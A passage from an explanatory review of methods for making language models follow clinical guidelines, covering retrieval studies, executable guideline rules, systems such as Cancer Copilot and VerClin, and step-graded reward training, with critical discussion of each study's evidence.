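The trial is good evidence that a model with whole guidelines in its prompt can write plans that follow them. It is weaker evidence about the doctors, since the guidelines were British and the doctors were not, as a referee pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). The trial also did not compare whole guidelines with chunks, so it cannot show that the long prompt produced the result. During the review, the team ran a simulated version of the study in which a newer Gemini model without AMIE's additions substantially outperformed AMIE built on an older one. Another referee, Cheng-Kuang Wu, concluded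 that better underlying models were the main source of the gains.

### How much retrieval adds for the strongest models

If the underlying model matters that much, retrieval may add less as models improve. Kim and colleagues tested this on 2,374 exam questions and 1,278 difficult published cases from the medical journal *JAMA*. They compared ordinary retrieval with an enhanced version, in which the model first reasons about the case to improve the search and a filter then removes passages that look irrelevant. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

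| Model | Exam questions, ordinary | Exam questions, enhanced | *JAMA* cases, ordinary | *JAMA* cases, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | -0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | -0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | -2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | -2.6 | -1.0 | -5.0 | -1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval made GPT-5.4, the strongest of these four models, worse on both tests. Enhanced retrieval did not help it either. It still scored one point lower on the exam questions than it did without retrieval, though that difference could be chance. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models have already learned most of what the passages contain, so they gain little from the passages, which can still mislead them. The enhanced search also depends on the model's first guess. In one child's case, the first guess was parvovirus and the model searched for that, so it never found the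 evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis.

Access to drug labels slightly improved one model's answers to drug questions. Palepu's team built a test from US and British drug references, choosing questions that an early Gemini model could answer only with the drug's label. On the 300 US questions, GPT-5 scored 71.7 per cent without the labels and 76.3 per cent with them, according to the *Peer Review File*.

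Vollmer and colleagues found a more consistent benefit. They asked five models 50 questions about the German guideline on oral cancer, with and without retrieval, and had another language model score the answers for accuracy from 1 to 5. Retrieval raised Mistral Small's score from 3.40 to 4.34. GPT-5's rise from 4.18 to 4.48 was not statistically significant, but its gain of 0.64 points on 25 further questions was. The share of GPT-5's answers that contained invented or contradicted content fell from 28 to 4 per cent.

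Those error rates depend heavily on who marks the answers. The judge found such content in 36 per cent of the answers Mistral gave without retrieval, while human reviewers in an earlier round had flagged only 1.3 per cent. Human marking was also hard to blind, because the experts could tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5 per cent of the time, even after the team removed the citations.

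The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their searches had different tasks. Vollmer's questions were about what one 156-page guideline recommends, and the search usually found the right section. The model DeepSeek scored 4.08 without the guideline, 4.44 with the search, and 4.96 when the team gave it the right section directly. Kim's questions covered general medicine, and the search had to find a few useful passages in a much larger collection. A hospital that wants answers from its own protocols is closer to Vollmer's situation, while a patient asking about a common symptom is closer to Kim's.

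Retrieval should therefore help most with knowledge that a model cannot have learned, such as last month's guideline change, a local protocol or the patient's own record. Kim and colleagues note that benchmarks like theirs rarely test this, so there is least evidence about the uses where retrieval should help most. Developers have also released stronger models since GPT-5.4. A hospital can find out whether retrieval helps for its own use by running the same questions with and without it, and repeating the test whenever it changes the model or the documents.

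A hospital choosing a system would also want to know how retrieval compares with older decision support that runs a guideline as rules. None of the language-model studies that van Kruijsdijk and colleagues reviewed made that comparison, and most used simulated cases.

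## Can a model be held to a guideline written as executable rules?

With retrieval, the model has to notice whether a guideline's exception applies to the patient. With an executable guideline, someone has already encoded the conditions and recommendations so that a program can evaluate them, and this encoding has always taken the most work. If the bladder-infection guideline were encoded this way, the program would check the woman's kidney function against the threshold of 45 before it recommended nitrofurantoin.

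### From chemotherapy protocols to guideline languages

ONCOCIN, Stanford's chemotherapy program, took its rules largely from the written protocols of cancer trials. A trial protocol often ran to 40 to 60 pages, and a major cancer centre might use 30 to 60 protocols at once, so busy physicians often set doses from memory. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* describes how Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues turned these documents into rules. Under one rule, which covers two drug combinations for Hodgkin's disease, a patient restarting treatment after an aborted cycle gets 75 per cent of the previous dose, provided the blood counts do not require a reduction. The program kept such rules separate from its "control blocks", which listed the steps of a task in order, such as the six steps for working out a dose.

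Encoding Stanford's most complex protocol, for a form of lung cancer, took only a month. But the protocols had gaps. The lymphoma protocols, for example, told doctors to "consider" another drug if vincristine proved too toxic, without explaining how to decide. Shortliffe and colleagues found it "arduous" to encode knowledge that the protocols did not state, and needed help from enthusiastic physicians. A grant abstract in the Grantome database describes a plan for OPAL, a program that would let oncologists enter new protocols without a computer scientist.

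Other groups designed general languages for guidelines. An Arden Syntax module holds the logic for one decision, such as whether to warn a doctor about a low potassium result. GLIF, Asbru and PROforma describe networks of decisions and actions that unfold over time, according to *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (2006). An Asbru plan can include conditions for starting or abandoning a treatment and the result it should achieve. *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (2024) gives the example of bringing diastolic blood pressure below 85. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* (2020) reports that all seven languages in a 2003 comparison could represent a guideline as a plan of actions over time.

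Hospitals hardly used executable guidelines. *Improving the Quality and Utility of Electronic Health Record Data through Ontologies* (2023) attributes this largely to the mismatch between the terms in guidelines and the data in patients' records. A rule may depend on whether cancer has reached the lymph nodes, while the record contains a radiologist's sentence about one enlarged node. Someone had to work out how to match records to rules for every condition, as well as encode the guideline. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) describes manual encoding as a process that takes months and is prone to errors. The review covered 47 studies of automated guideline development, 26 of them on encoding, and found no validated system that handled the whole process in a working guideline programme.

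Developers now use language models to read both guidelines and patients' records. Their designs differ in how much of the decision they leave to the model.

### A flowchart in the prompt

The simplest design gives the model the whole decision procedure and tells it to follow the steps. *Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this design, HemaGuide, which was built in Heidelberg for blood cancers. The team wrote the treatment guidelines as plain-text flowcharts, one for each disease. For a standard case, HemaGuide puts the whole flowchart and the patient's details in the prompt. The model recommends a treatment and lists the decision points it passed through, so a physician can check the route.

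In a test on 15 cases, two haematologists compared the recommendations with those of the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists. The model alone did not match the board in any case. With only the flowchart added, it matched the board in all five cases that the guidelines covered, but in one of five advanced cases. Patients who have already had several treatments often fall outside the flowchart, much as some of ONCOCIN's patients fell outside the protocols. For these patients, HemaGuide also searches more than 2,000 past board cases and the medical literature, which raised the number of matches in the advanced cases to four out of five.

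The complete system agreed with a Munich hospital's board in 81.8 per cent of 555 cases. In a one-month trial at Heidelberg, where the doctors did not see its advice, it agreed with the board in 53 of 64 cases. About half of all the disagreements were over a different regimen that the guidelines also allowed. These totals combine flowchart cases with advanced ones, so they do not measure how reliably the model follows a flowchart.

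The list of decision points resembles MYCIN's reply to HOW, but the model writes it as part of its answer, so it may not show how the model chose the treatment. An ordinary program could check that the listed points form a connected path ending at the recommended treatment, but not whether the model answered the question at each point correctly for this patient.

### A tree the model walks

In a stricter design, a program asks the model one question from the flowchart at a time and uses the yes-or-no answer to choose the next branch. The model cannot skip a step or recommend a treatment that is not at the end of a branch.

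Oniani, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Large Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, compared this design with putting the guideline in the prompt. They drew American advice on treating COVID-19 outside hospital as a tree with thirteen routes to eight possible recommendations, then wrote three imaginary patients for each route. The table gives F-scores, which have a maximum of 1 and fall when a method makes wrong recommendations or misses right ones.

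| Model | No guideline | Guideline in the prompt as if-then steps | Tree walked one question at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA-13b | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 gained most from taking one question at a time, while GPT-4 could follow the written steps almost as well. All four models tested are now obsolete. The test was also easy in one respect, because the researchers built every patient from a path through the tree.

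Two physicians on the team then rated seven written replies from each of the seven better methods for wrong, missing or harmful content, with 2 as the best score. GPT-4's replies from the tree had the lowest average, 1.10, while its replies from the if-then steps scored a perfect 2. Seven replies are too few to rank the methods, but the result suggests that a program can reach the right branch and still give the patient a poor answer.

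When a model walks a tree, one mistake can also invalidate every step after it. If the model answers each question correctly 97 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer all of seven questions correctly only about 81 per cent of the time.

Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, tried the method on psychiatric diagnosis by adapting decision trees from a handbook to the DSM-5-TR, the standard American manual of mental disorders. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, reports that the researchers used some of their 93 published case descriptions to refine the questions. The models had trouble telling substance use from the side effects of medical treatment. They also misread "ego-dystonic", a term for thoughts that feel alien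 to the person having them. The researchers had to spell out these points for the models because the handbook's readers are clinicians who already know them.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly, it found 76.7 per cent of the correct diagnoses, but only 40.4 per cent of the diagnoses it gave were correct. With the trees, it found 70.9 per cent, and 65.3 per cent of those it gave were correct. For every 100 correct diagnoses in the cases, GPT-4o would give about 113 wrong ones without the trees and 38 with them. It would also miss about six more correct diagnoses with the trees. The whole benefit came from fewer false positives, and the loss of correct diagnoses was statistically significant in four of the six experiments.

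Stronger models may need such rules less. A follow-up, *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026), replaced the trees with a simpler filter. A program showed the model its own diagnoses two at a time and prompted it to judge whether the patient needed both. Over 106 cases, the filter removed 54 wrong diagnoses and 3 correct ones from the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash. It removed 8 wrong ones and 9 correct ones from those of o3-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Even without the filter, about 76 per cent of o3-pro's diagnoses were correct, a higher figure than GPT-4o's with the trees, although the two studies used different sets of cases.

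### Facts from the model, logic from a program

The company Color Health and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) went further and gave the decision to ordinary code. Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues (2025), in *Expertise Is What We Want*, call their design the Large Language Expert. They used it to build Cancer Copilot, which lists the tests and scans that a newly diagnosed cancer patient needs before treatment and marks those already done. It works like this:

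1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a guideline and extracts the possible recommendations, the yes-or-no questions they depend on, and a logical rule for each recommendation.
2. Experts review the rules, which remain readable, and resolve any contradictions or gaps that the logical form exposes.
3. For each patient, a language model answers every question "yes", "no" or "unknown" from the medical record. It adds an explanation and the sentences it relied on.
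4. A clinician checks the answers and corrects any that are wrong.
5. Ordinary code applies the rules to the answers, so the same answers always make the same tests relevant.
6. A language model writes a summary of the reasons, and the clinician reviews the final list.

Under one of the rules, a patient with breast cancer who is younger than 65 should be offered a panel of genetic tests. A doctor who disagrees can see whether the problem is the rule or the patient's age, as with PUFF's rule for emphysema. The language model turns a doctor's notes into the facts that the rules need, a task that kept the older guideline languages out of hospitals.

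The design also addresses maintenance. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres, has nearly 90 guidelines and made more than 200 updates to them in one year. When a guideline changes, experts edit the affected rules and save them as a new version. Hospitals can adopt it when their staff are ready, and an auditor can judge an old decision by the rules in force at the time.

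Hospitals can also stack one knowledge base on another. UCSF could put the national guidelines at the bottom, those of a professional society above them, and its own rules on top. If two rules conflict, the program applies the higher one or shows the conflict to the clinician. Al-Dajani and colleagues warn that a higher rule may override part of a lower one by accident. Suppose that under a national rule, patients qualify for a test if they are under 65 or have a family history of cancer, and a hospital adds a rule that everyone under 70 qualifies. If the hospital's rule replaces the national one, a 75-year-old with a family history no longer qualifies.

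### What one physician corrected

The team tested Cancer Copilot twice on 50 breast cancer and 50 colon cancer patients, first using their records up to diagnosis and then using their records up to the start of treatment. A primary care physician reviewed the output.

| | Answers to the yes-or-no questions | Recommended tests and scans |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 12,532 | 2,971 |
| Changed by the physician | 260 (2.1%) | 135 (4.5%) |
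| Valid corrections | 1.3% | 4.2% |
| Problems caused by the anonymised records | 0.7% | none |
| The physician's own mistakes | 0.1% | 0.3% |

These rates are per item, so they understate how many patients' lists would need correcting. An average list had about 15 tests and scans. If valid corrections were spread at random, a rate of 4.2 per cent would mean that about half of the lists needed at least one. The real share may be lower, because the corrections probably clustered in difficult patients. Al-Dajani and colleagues accept that the system is not accurate enough to work without a clinician.

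Wrong inferences caused 40.4 per cent of the valid corrections to the answers. In one case the model inferred that a woman was postmenopausal because she was over 50, and the physician changed the answer to "unknown". Another 36.6 per cent involved dates, as when the model classified a patient who had been 56 at diagnosis as over 65. The remaining 23.0 per cent came from ambiguous questions. For example, when the question was whether the cancer was "advanced disease (stage III)", the model could also answer yes for stage IV, to which the rule did not apply.

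Dates accounted for 47.2 per cent of the valid corrections to the recommendations. Not all of these corrections changed the advice. One summary gave the age of a 55-year-old as 62, but both ages were under the limit of 65 for genetic testing. Ordinary code can work out an age from two dates without error, so the team plans to stop using the model for this. More generally, having the model extract a number and code compare it with the threshold is safer than asking the model whether the threshold has been passed.

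A further 39.2 per cent were classed as clinical judgement, meaning that the physician departed from the encoded guideline. In one case, the system took kidney failure and an enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had reached other organs, so it recommended a whole-body scan. The physician removed the scan because the cancer had caused neither problem. Al-Dajani and colleagues expect that such corrections will always be needed. But this one looks partly like an encoding problem, since "signs of organ involvement" presumably means involvement by cancer. A guideline written for oncologists can leave that unstated, but the question given to the model needed to include it. The other 13.6 per cent were wrong inferences about whether a test was relevant or already complete.

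The study is weaker evidence of accuracy than its low correction rates suggest. The only reviewer worked for Color Health and saw the system's answers before forming a view. For breast cancer, the physician took a median of 5.2 minutes to approve about 89 answers, or roughly 3.5 seconds each. That is enough time to spot an odd answer, but too little to check each one against the record. The rates therefore measure how often the physician objected, and they count any missed errors as correct answers. An independent specialist's answers to the same questions, based only on the record, would provide a better standard. The study also did not compare the system with a model that had the guideline in its prompt, so it cannot show how much the executable rules added.

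### Missing and conflicting facts

A clinician using Cancer Copilot can look up an unknown fact, but a patient typing to a chatbot mentions only what seems important. VerClin, a system that Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, handles incomplete accounts by giving each statement one of four values:

- entailed, if the case supports it
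- contradicted, if the case supports its opposite
- both, if the case contains evidence for and against it
- unknown, if the case does not settle it.

The researchers illustrate the system with an invented 52-year-old man who has had chest tightness on exertion for four days. He is mildly breathless but has not fainted. His first troponin test, which detects heart damage, is normal. He has also just taken a 13-hour flight and has a sore left calf, which together raise the possibility of a blood clot that has travelled to the lungs. He asks whether he can go home.

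Suppose a guideline recommends looking for a clot if the patient is breathless and either has made a long journey or has a swollen calf. Breathlessness and the journey are entailed. Swelling is unknown, because the patient mentioned only soreness. The "or" condition is still entailed, since it needs only one entailed part and the journey is enough. The "and" condition needs every part to be entailed, and both are, so the guideline applies. The normal troponin result is not part of the rule, so it cannot cancel it.

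If a nurse's note said that he had not travelled, the value for the journey would become "both". Whether his calf was swollen would still be unknown, so the "or" condition and the whole rule would also be "both". VerClin would no longer treat the condition as proved, but it would keep the conflict on record. If the rule required a journey and a swollen calf, its value would be unknown. A program that treated everything unmentioned as false would have dropped the guideline.

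VerClin then queries a language model about the unknown conditions that could change the outcome. The model may use only evidence from the case, and VerClin leaves a condition marked unknown if the model cannot support its answer. Ordinary code then recalculates the result. Fan and colleagues call this step semantic closure.

Guidelines can also have exclusions, which rule a guideline out only if they are entailed, not if they are unknown. This is sensible for a warning about blood clots, which missing information should not suppress, but riskier for a drug recommendation. If a guideline excludes pregnant patients and a woman has not said whether she is pregnant, the recommendation still goes to the next stage.

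VerClin orders the guidelines that apply by rating the strength of the match separately from the harm of overlooking the advice. MYCIN's certainty factors had mixed the two. VerClin ranks the harm as a priority from 0 (critical) to 3 (low) and the match from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak), then adds the two ranks and 1. A critical warning with a weak match scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, so it comes before low-priority advice with a strong match, which scores 1 + 3 + 0 = 4. The sum still treats one step of priority as equal to one step of match strength, which is a choice rather than a medical fact.

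Language models acting as specialists then judge whether each matched guideline suits the patient, and VerClin keeps any guideline that at least one of them accepts. Finally, GPT-5.2 writes the reply from the specialist models' recommendations and the guidelines' original sentences. In an illustrative case, an ordinary reply leans towards sending the man home, while VerClin advises him to stay until doctors have checked for a heart problem and a clot. The researchers constructed this comparison to explain the system, so it is not a test result.

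### What VerClin's scores measure

Fan and colleagues tested VerClin on two versions of HealthBench, which scores replies against criteria written by physicians, and on the reasoning and safety questions from LLMEval-Med. The retrieval system in the table gave GPT-5.2 the five passages that best matched the question.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med, replies rated usable |
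|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, default reasoning | 37.64 | 41.17 | 79.62% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31% |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52% |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52% |

VerClin beat retrieval by 4.73 points on HealthBench Hard and 4.49 on HealthBench Professional. On LLMEval-Med the two tied, with retrieval ahead on reasoning and VerClin ahead on safety and ethics. Most of the improvement on HealthBench Professional came from access to the guidance, since retrieval alone added almost 23 points to GPT-5.2's score at high reasoning.

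The researchers then removed parts of VerClin and repeated the HealthBench Professional test. Without semantic closure, the score fell by 8.65 points to 65.56, below the score for plain retrieval. The formal rules therefore depended on a language model's judgement to match them to what people had written. The score fell to 68.70 when the final model received only the specialists' recommendations, without the guidelines' original sentences. Removing a component that represented clinical facts in a fixed, typed form raised the score by 0.54 points.

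No version of the system replaced only the executable rules with a model's own choice of guidelines, so how much the rules contributed remains unclear.

Refinement from failure traces also mattered. When VerClin failed to match a guideline correctly, the record of its reasoning showed the cause, such as a fact it had not extracted, a medical term it did not recognise, or a badly encoded condition. The researchers corrected that component and replayed the case. This resembles Davis's session with TEIRESIAS, but a correction to a term or condition can affect every case that uses it, whereas a ripple-down exception applies only where it was added.

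Without these corrections, VerClin scored 69.45 on HealthBench Professional, about the same as retrieval. The researchers based the corrections on failures in the same benchmarks they then used for the final scores. They acknowledge that the results show how well they fitted VerClin to those benchmarks and cannot show how it would do on new cases.

The researchers had a language model derive the rules from the benchmarks' own guidance and scoring criteria, rather than from published clinical guidelines. They say they excluded the test set to avoid leaking answers. But their results on specialist screening distinguish guidance written for the case in hand from guidance written for other cases, which suggests that some of the catalogue was very close to the test. Retrieval used the same catalogue, so this casts more doubt on VerClin's lead over GPT-5.2 alone than on its lead over retrieval.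 The researchers also scored each system only once, and used an earlier version of VerClin for HealthBench Hard because rerunning the benchmark with a later one would have needed about 36,000 more judgements from a language model.

VerClin does not check the final text. GPT-5.2 has instructions to include the accepted guidance, but it can leave out a warning that the rules correctly selected.

### Where errors can still enter

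Cancer Copilot and VerClin both use code to get from the facts to a conclusion. Given the same rules and facts, the code always reaches the same conclusion, and it cannot skip a condition in the middle of a long document. HemaGuide instead puts a flowchart in the prompt, which guarantees neither.

Reliable logic also repeats encoding mistakes more consistently. If someone types 54 instead of 45 as the kidney threshold, the program will withhold nitrofurantoin from every woman whose result is between the two. A pharmacist could find the error by testing the program on imaginary patients with results of 44, 45 and 46 and comparing its advice with the guideline. Software can find other faults by examining the rules, as the ONCOCIN team's checker did. Altammami and colleagues report that such checks have detected inconsistencies and gaps that human reviewers missed.

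The facts need a separate check for each patient. Cancer Copilot shows the clinician the sentence behind each answer, which makes a wrongly extracted fact easier to catch. A patient using a chatbot at home could check and correct a short list of the facts that determined the advice, such as her age, her medicines and whether she is pregnant. But she may not know her kidney function, and the rule cannot work without it.

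MYCIN had less trouble with wording because it filled in templates from its rules. A modern system could print the recommendation, dose and warnings directly from the executable guideline and let the language model write only the explanation around them. The result would read less smoothly, and the model could still contradict the fixed text. But the warnings would reach the patient even if the model left them out of its explanation.

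## Can expert reasoning be trained into a model by grading its steps?

Cancer Copilot and VerClin keep a guideline's logic outside the language model. Other developers try to train the model itself to reason more like a specialist by grading what it writes. They can reward it for a correct final answer, which is called outcome supervision, or for sound steps along the way, which is called process supervision. If a model reaches the right treatment through a mistake, outcome supervision reinforces the mistake too.

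Grading a model's steps comes from work on mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only the answers to school problems produced about as many correct answers as grading the steps did, but that correct steps required feedback on the steps or a trained scorer that imitated such feedback. A year later Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in solutions to harder problems. A scorer trained on those labels picked a correct solution for 78 per cent of the test problems, compared with 72 per cent for a scorer trained only on whether answers were right.

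### How a model learns to score steps

A step-scoring model, or process reward model, is a language model that developers have retrained to grade each step of a written solution. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training method. Developers place a marker after each step and label the step correct or incorrect. At each marker, the model gives a probability that the step is correct, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. For a step given a 0.9 probability of being correct, the penalty is 0.11 if the step is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

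Suppose a model writes two four-step chains of reasoning about a woman with a bladder infection, and both recommend the same antibiotic. The scorer gives the steps of the first chain 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.95, which multiply to 0.32. It gives every step of the second chain 0.85, which multiplies to 0.52, so the program chooses the second chain. Outcome supervision would reward both equally. An engineer can also use the 0.4 to locate a possible error, such as a misreading of her kidney function. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical step scorers, counts a step as correct if its score is at least 0.5, so the third step would fail.

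Multiplying step scores penalises long chains. Nine steps at 0.9 each give 0.39, while three steps at 0.8 give 0.51, so a chain that checks every reason not to give a drug can score lower than one that skips most of them. Yun and colleagues instead give a chain the score of its weakest step, so the nine-step chain scores higher, at 0.9 to 0.8. MYCIN similarly gave a rule's premise the strength of its weakest condition.

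Step scores can also weight a vote. If a model answers a question five times, three chains might reach answer A with scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and two might reach answer B with scores of 0.8 and 0.6. A simple vote picks A, but a weighted vote picks B, because B's scores add up to 1.4 and A's to 0.9. None of this changes the model that wrote the chains. To change it, developers train it on its best-scoring chains or use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Both make high-scoring output more likely.

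### Who decides whether a step is correct?

Physicians could label the steps, but labeling thousands of cases would take a great deal of their time. A common shortcut needs only the answer key. A model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the correct answer. If two out of eight do, the step gets 0.25. However, a sound step gets a low label whenever the model cannot solve the rest of a hard case.

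Yun and colleagues give the example of a medical exam question about a 46-year-old woman with double vision, bulging eyes and an enlarged thyroid gland. The question asks what is causing her eye complaints. The model correctly connects them with thyroid disease in its first two steps, but in the fifth it blames overactive nerves, which leads to the wrong answer. The shortcut gave low labels to the two correct steps as well as the fifth, because the model almost never reached the right answer from any of them.

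*Med-PRM* instead used a large language model to label each step, giving it the correct answer and passages retrieved from medical texts and guidelines. One passage explained that overactive nerves can make the eyelids retract in any patient with an overactive thyroid, but that double vision is a symptom of a separate eye condition found only in Graves' disease. The labelling model marked the first two steps correct and the last two wrong, as the medical experts had.

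Over 180 steps, these labels correlated with the experts' at 0.74 on easy questions and 0.71 on hard ones. Labels based on the share of successful attempts correlated at 0.64 on easy questions but only 0.34 on hard ones. The difference is large on the hard questions, which matter most, but the 180 steps came from just six questions. The labelling model also had the correct answers, which the finished scorer does not have.

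The method is appealing because the labelled data cost less than $20, but no physician wrote or approved the individual training labels. The expertise came from the documents, the answer key and the labelling model's earlier training. *C-MIG* (2026), which trains a diagnostic model by a different method, notes that the competence of a stronger "teacher" model limits the rewards it provides. If the teacher reproduces a common misconception about a disease, and the search finds no passage that contradicts it, the scorer will learn to grade the misconception as a correct step.

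### What the step scores added

Yun and colleagues tested the scorer on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three small models. For the votes, each model answered every question 64 times.

| Model | Single answer | Simple vote | Vote weighted by step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.8 | 74.9 | 78.2 |
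| UltraMedical-8B | 67.5 | 75.6 | 79.9 |
| Meerkat-8B | 66.7 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

Of Meerkat's 13.7-point gain, 9.4 points came from answering 64 times and voting, and the step scores added the other 4.3. For all three models, picking the single highest-scoring chain gave fewer correct answers than the weighted vote. It also depended more on how developers had labelled the steps. Averaged over all the benchmarks, picking the top chain did worse than a simple vote when the scorer was trained on the shortcut's labels, but still did better with *Med-PRM*.

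The researchers' comparison also includes OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 94.0 on the same questions without a step scorer. The results therefore show that step scores can help a small model, but not that a strong model needs them. Apart from the 180 expert labels, the evidence that the steps improved is that more final answers were right, which is the measure process supervision was supposed to go beyond.

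Clinical quality is harder to score than correctness. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2025) describes a scorer for the notes doctors write after seeing a patient. It was 98.8 per cent accurate at distinguishing good notes from notes containing errors, but only 56.2 per cent accurate at picking the note physicians preferred.

### Steps checked by fixed rules or clinicians' criteria

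Some medical tasks already have rules for each step, so a program can do the grading. One is risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether flaws in a study could have distorted its results. Published criteria set out the questions and how the answers lead to a verdict. In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, ordinary code checks each intermediate judgement against those rules and rewards the model based on the results. The resulting model scored 6.5 per cent higher than one rewarded only for the verdict on F1, a measure that combines missed and false findings. Because the scoring doesn't use a teacher model, it can't reproduce such a model's misconceptions. However, someone must first do the work of writing a guideline that a program can execute.

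Where no such rules exist, clinicians can write criteria for the steps. *FaithMed* (2026) trains a model that searches for evidence before it answers. Its criteria follow the stages of evidence-based medicine, covering how well the model frames the question, searches for evidence, appraises that evidence, and applies it to the patient. The training method compares steps taken in similar situations, so a search earns credit for being better than the other searches the model might have made at that point.

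### Rewarding a guideline's path

A clinical guideline already contains the steps a developer might want to reward. In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained models on MedGUIDE, a set of cancer questions built from guideline decision trees, with a reference path for each case. They measured how accurate the answers were and how closely the written reasoning followed the guideline.

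| Training given to the model Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Examples of correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then rewards for correct answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Examples of correct answers with the reference path | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER, the researchers' method | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Adding the reference path to the examples taught the model to write reasoning that looked like the guideline. Adherence rose by 18 points, but accuracy on the patient cases fell by 14 points.

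Bhatt and Zitnik offer two explanations. Several valid paths can lead to the same treatment, so a reward for matching one of them penalizes the others. A valid path can also fail to fully answer the question. In their example, British and Brazilian guidelines follow different paths to a blood test for heart damage, and a full answer about when to use the test goes beyond the last step of either path.

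GUIDER deals with both problems by having the model play two roles. In one, it learns from the reference paths and writes four candidate paths for each case. In the other, it writes its own path and an answer. The reward is 0 if the answer is wrong, however good the path, and 1 plus a bonus if the answer is correct. The bonus depends on how closely the path resembles the candidates, with more weight on candidates that cover more of the reference path.

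The table's comparison of GUIDER with the single-path rewards is not quite fair. GUIDER's training started from the model that had already reached 78.0 by learning answers, whereas training with single-path rewards started from the model at 64.0. Some of GUIDER's 14-point lead in final accuracy may therefore come from its better start rather than from rewarding several paths.

The bonus is also a crude measure of clinical agreement. It compares the words in two paths after removing common words and anything of one or two characters. "Kidney function below 45" and "renal clearance under 45" therefore don't match at all, because the program discards the number and they share no other words. "No spread to lymph nodes" and "spread to lymph nodes" match perfectly, because it discards the "no". Bhatt and Zitnik acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent wording. Matching opposite findings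 is a more dangerous error, since it gives full credit for the opposite of the correct finding.

Training with GUIDER taught a small model one family of guidelines well, but what it learned carried over only partly to other questions. On MedGUIDE, the small model scored 82.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger general model, scored 70.0. On RealMedQA, a set of realistic clinical questions outside the training material, the small model scored 1.9 out of 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2.8.

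A model trained this way can answer without the guideline. This is convenient, but it leaves the answers only partly grounded. When a committee changes a recommendation, the developer has to retrain the model. A clinician can compare the written path with the current guideline, but the path doesn't identify which version the model learned from.

### Rubrics as a way of writing down expertise

Most medical advice has no reference path, so developers instead ask experts to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good reply. The best-known collection is OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), for which 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for faults. A language model judges which criteria the reply meets.

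Suppose the rubric for a message about chest pain gives 10 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance, 5 for asking whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw, and 3 for telling her to rest. It subtracts 8 for advising her to wait until tomorrow. A reply that recommends an ambulance and rest gets 13 of the 18 available points, or 72 per cent.

Writing those four lines is a form of knowledge elicitation. As with MYCIN's certainty factors, it is unclear what the points measure. The 10 might reflect how likely a heart attack is, how bad it would be to miss one, or both.

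Zhang, Wang and colleagues used a more systematic method in *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (October 2026). The benchmark draws on the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer that starts behind the nose. They divided care into six phases, from the first tests to follow-up, and wrote templates for what each phase requires. They then filled in the templates from each patient's record, using only what doctors knew at the time. This produced 17,688 criteria, about 19 for each decision point. Like the engineers who followed KADS, they worked out the structure of the task before collecting the details.

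The method separated missing advice from wrong advice. Across 30 models, replies about the first tests omitted 33.4 per cent of the required decisions and got 0.3 per cent wrong. Replies about staging (working out how far the cancer has spread) omitted 3.1 per cent and got 48.2 per cent wrong. A checklist in the prompt might fix the omissions, but it will not help a model that misapplies the staging rules.

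Three clinical experts marked 108 of the replies, and any two of them agreed on 84.0 per cent of the criteria. The judging model agreed with the experts on 80.1 per cent, almost as often as they agreed with one another. Agreement was lowest, at about 69 per cent for both, on whether a reply had correctly judged the patient's current state and whether the evidence was sufficient for a decision.

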